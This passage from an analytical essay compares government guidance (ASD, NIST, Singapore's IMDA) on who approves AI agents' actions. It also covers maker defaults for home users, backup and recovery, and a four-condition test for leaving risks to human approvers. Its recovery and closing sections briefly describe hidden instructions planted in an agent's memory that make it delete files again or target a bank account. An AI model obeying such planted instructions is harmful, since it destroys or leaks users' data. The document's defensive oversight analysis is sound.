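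They say designers or operators must decide when an agent needs human approval, and must never leave that decision to the agent. People should approve actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. To find these actions, organisations should classify the agent's possible actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

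The agencies give much less guidance on who should approve an agent's requests. They want organisations to expand an agent's access in stages, as operators and users come to understand its limitations, and to "build AI literacy". But they don't say what an approver must know, so a firm could follow their advice on approval and still send every request to an office worker who doesn't understand the command.

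NIST, the US standards institute, is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project on how to identify agents and control their access. They mostly asked questions, including how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do, how to issue and revoke its keys, and how to link its identity to a human's so that a record shows who authorised an action. They made no proposals about training or the competence of approvers.

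The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk by one of the paper's authors. The institute's cybersecurity centre has since released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, according to the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE). The project could eventually help a firm prove who pressed "Allow", but it does not cover whether that person understood the question.

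Singapore has gone furthest in addressing the people who approve agents' actions. IMDA issued its framework in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May after industry feedback, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA tells organisations to make sure approvers have the expertise to evaluate what the agent does, and gives the example of people who use an agent to write software but can't judge whether the code is robust. It recommends training approvers to recognise common failures, keeping approval requests short, stating the risk clearly and, for high-risk actions, requiring a written reason for the decision. It also says that the agent should not act if no approver is available.

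IMDA also distinguishes two groups of users. People who deal with an organisation's agent from outside, such as customers, mainly need to know that they are talking to an agent, what it can do, how it uses their data and which person to contact if it goes wrong. People who use agents in their own work need training as well, in how to oversee the agent and how to keep the skills to do the job without it. Their duties include attending that training, following the organisation's policies and reporting problems promptly.

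| | Makers | Organisations | Users | Competence of approvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate | Build in approval points, logs and rollback | Choose low-risk tasks, limit access and assign responsibility | No separate list of duties | General AI literacy |
| Booth and colleagues | Questions about identity and access standards | Questions about revocation, logs and delegation | A link between each agent and its user | Not covered |
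| IMDA | Disclose capabilities and provide security controls | Set limits, choose approval points, train and audit | Attend training, follow policy and report problems | Expertise to evaluate the agent's actions |

IMDA's expertise requirement is the most useful provision in the three documents, but applying it to the invoice job would mean splitting the approval. The worker could confirm which invoices to delete, and either someone in IT would review the command or a fixed limit would restrict it.

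### Users with no administrator

A household or a three-person firm has no administrator to check a command, list permitted folders, read the logs or answer a request for a connector. Booth and colleagues leave agents for individuals to possible later work because organisations have more control over their agents and the systems those agents use. Starting with organisations is sensible, but it delays work on agents for individuals, who have the least help.

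One answer is that the maker must then act as the administrator. It already chooses the defaults, runs the connector directory and issues the updates. It also has the technical knowledge the user lacks, and one good decision protects everyone who installs the product. A freelancer can't do any of this work, and a million freelancers trying to do it separately would waste effort.

In practice, home users rely on the defaults the maker chooses. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it gave Enterprise administrators time to review the change and promised to email them before switching their organisations. People without an administrator got it first, with a notice in the product but no such review. The evidence suggests that auto mode protects most people better than the prompts it replaced, so these users probably benefited first, but a bad default introduced the same way would also reach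 them first.

IMDA wants organisations to review material changes to an agent, such as a new model or more autonomy, before adopting them. Home users can't carry out such a review, so the maker should install security fixes automatically but leave new powers off until the user turns them on. For example, an update shouldn't let an agent that could only draft email start sending it without the user's approval.

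The maker can block any connector it hasn't reviewed, as an IT department would. Anthropic already continually reviews the connectors in its own directory. A strict block would protect novices better than a warning, but it would let the maker decide which other companies' services, including competitors', its customers can use. A reasonable compromise is to block unreviewed connectors by default and let the user open one at a time, without access to anything else.

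There are two good objections to giving the maker this role. First, its interests differ from the user's. An employer's administrator works for the firm, whereas the maker earns more when people connect more services and use the agent more often. It may still choose safe defaults, because accidents are bad for business. Second, the maker doesn't know what the user values. It can find out that a folder contains 4,000 photographs, but not that 12 are the only pictures of someone's grandmother.

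The argument therefore applies to technical decisions but not personal ones. The maker can decide that an agent should never have permanent access to a whole disk, but the user has to say which folder matters. Unlike most households, a very small firm can pay an outside IT contractor to set the limits once and review them every few months. This costs much less than an employee and gives the worker somebody to call.

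### What backups can and can't repair

Some bad deletions will get through no matter who sets the limits. A backup helps because deleting one copy of a file leaves the others intact. It doesn't help with disclosure, which gives someone else a copy. For example, restoring a folder of invoices doesn't remove a supplier's bank details from a stranger's inbox.

Some disclosures can be partly repaired. If an agent leaks a password or key, the owner can cancel it, which makes the leaked copy useless unless somebody has already used it. A supplier can change its bank account with some trouble, but nobody can change a salary history or a diagnosis. So backup and undo justify looser limits on deletion, but not on sending data out. The nearest thing to undo for email is a delay, such as holding each message for ten minutes so that the worker can stop a bad one if they look at it in time.

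For deletion, the age of the backup determines how much the firm loses. If the firm makes one copy a day and an accident is equally likely at any hour, it loses half a day's changes on average and a full day's at worst. How long it keeps old copies matters more when nobody notices the damage quickly. Suppose the firm keeps copies for 30 days and the agent corrupts an invoice that nobody opens until the accountant prepares the tax return seven months later. By then, every remaining backup contains the corrupted version. Keeping backups for 30 days is fine for recovering a vanished folder but nearly useless for documents that people consult once a year, so the firm should keep a yearly copy of those.

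A synchronised folder works as a backup only if it also keeps earlier versions, because the service may copy a deletion to every device within seconds. The agent must not be able to delete the backup, or one bad command could destroy both copies. Somebody also has to try restoring a file before an emergency, because otherwise people often discover during the emergency that the backup has stopped running. For a home user, the agent's maker could arrange most of this by saving a protected copy before the agent's first change and offering one button to restore it.

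Recovery should include the agent as well as the files. Anthropic warns that a hidden instruction can stay in an agent's memory, or in the files it reloads at startup, and take effect in every later session. If the firm restores the invoices but leaves the instruction, the agent may delete them again the next morning. The safest order is to cancel the agent's credentials, clear or restore its memory, and only then restore the folder. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that developers provide a way to return an agent to a known good state. Home users would need a button that does this for them.

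### When to leave a risk to people

These considerations suggest a test. A designer or a firm should leave a risk to administrative controls only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. No feasible engineered limit remains. A limit is feasible if it would prevent more loss than it costs in money and blocked work.
2. The loss is bounded or recoverable, even if the person responsible gets it wrong.
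3. A named person is competent to act, with the time to do it and the authority to stop the agent.
4. Somebody measures how well that person and the procedure perform.

In the invoice job, checking the summary meets the conditions. Software can compare the totals, but only the bookkeeper can judge a disputed invoice, and the firm can correct an internal summary the following week. Choosing which colleague receives the summary also meets them, provided that software limits the choice to people inside the firm and keeps the invoices out of the message. Sending the whole folder outside the firm fails the second condition, however careful the worker is. A new connector fails the third condition if nobody in the firm understands what it can do, so the firm should leave it off until someone with that knowledge can review it.

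The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change the agent's actions and how quickly they respond, because people who rarely object or who respond quickly may be approving by reflex. These figures are easy to collect, but approval rates are of little use when most requests are harmless. The firm learns more by checking finished work. Dayos, a business software company in one of IMDA's case studies, sorts its internal IT requests by how serious a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the simplest 60 percent, such as password resets, once the user confirms. Another 30 percent need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't touch the remaining 10 percent. Every two weeks, a reviewer examines a selection of the automated cases. Dayos doesn't give the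 error rate from these reviews.

Finding no errors in a small sample is weak evidence that errors are rare. If a reviewer checks 50 randomly chosen cases and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To lower that limit to 1 percent, the reviewer would have to check about 300 cases and find no errors. A small firm that produces 20 summaries a year could check them all, find nothing wrong and still be unable to rule out an error rate of 14 percent. It therefore has to rely mostly on the second condition and keep the possible loss small.

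The test is even stricter for someone at home. The only person to name is the user, who can judge what they want but perhaps nothing technical, and nobody measures how well they do. It is reasonable to let them decide which blurred photographs an agent should delete if the software keeps a copy for a year. But they shouldn't be the only safeguard against a hidden instruction that targets their bank account. If the maker can't limit what the agent can do with the account, the agent shouldn't have access to it.
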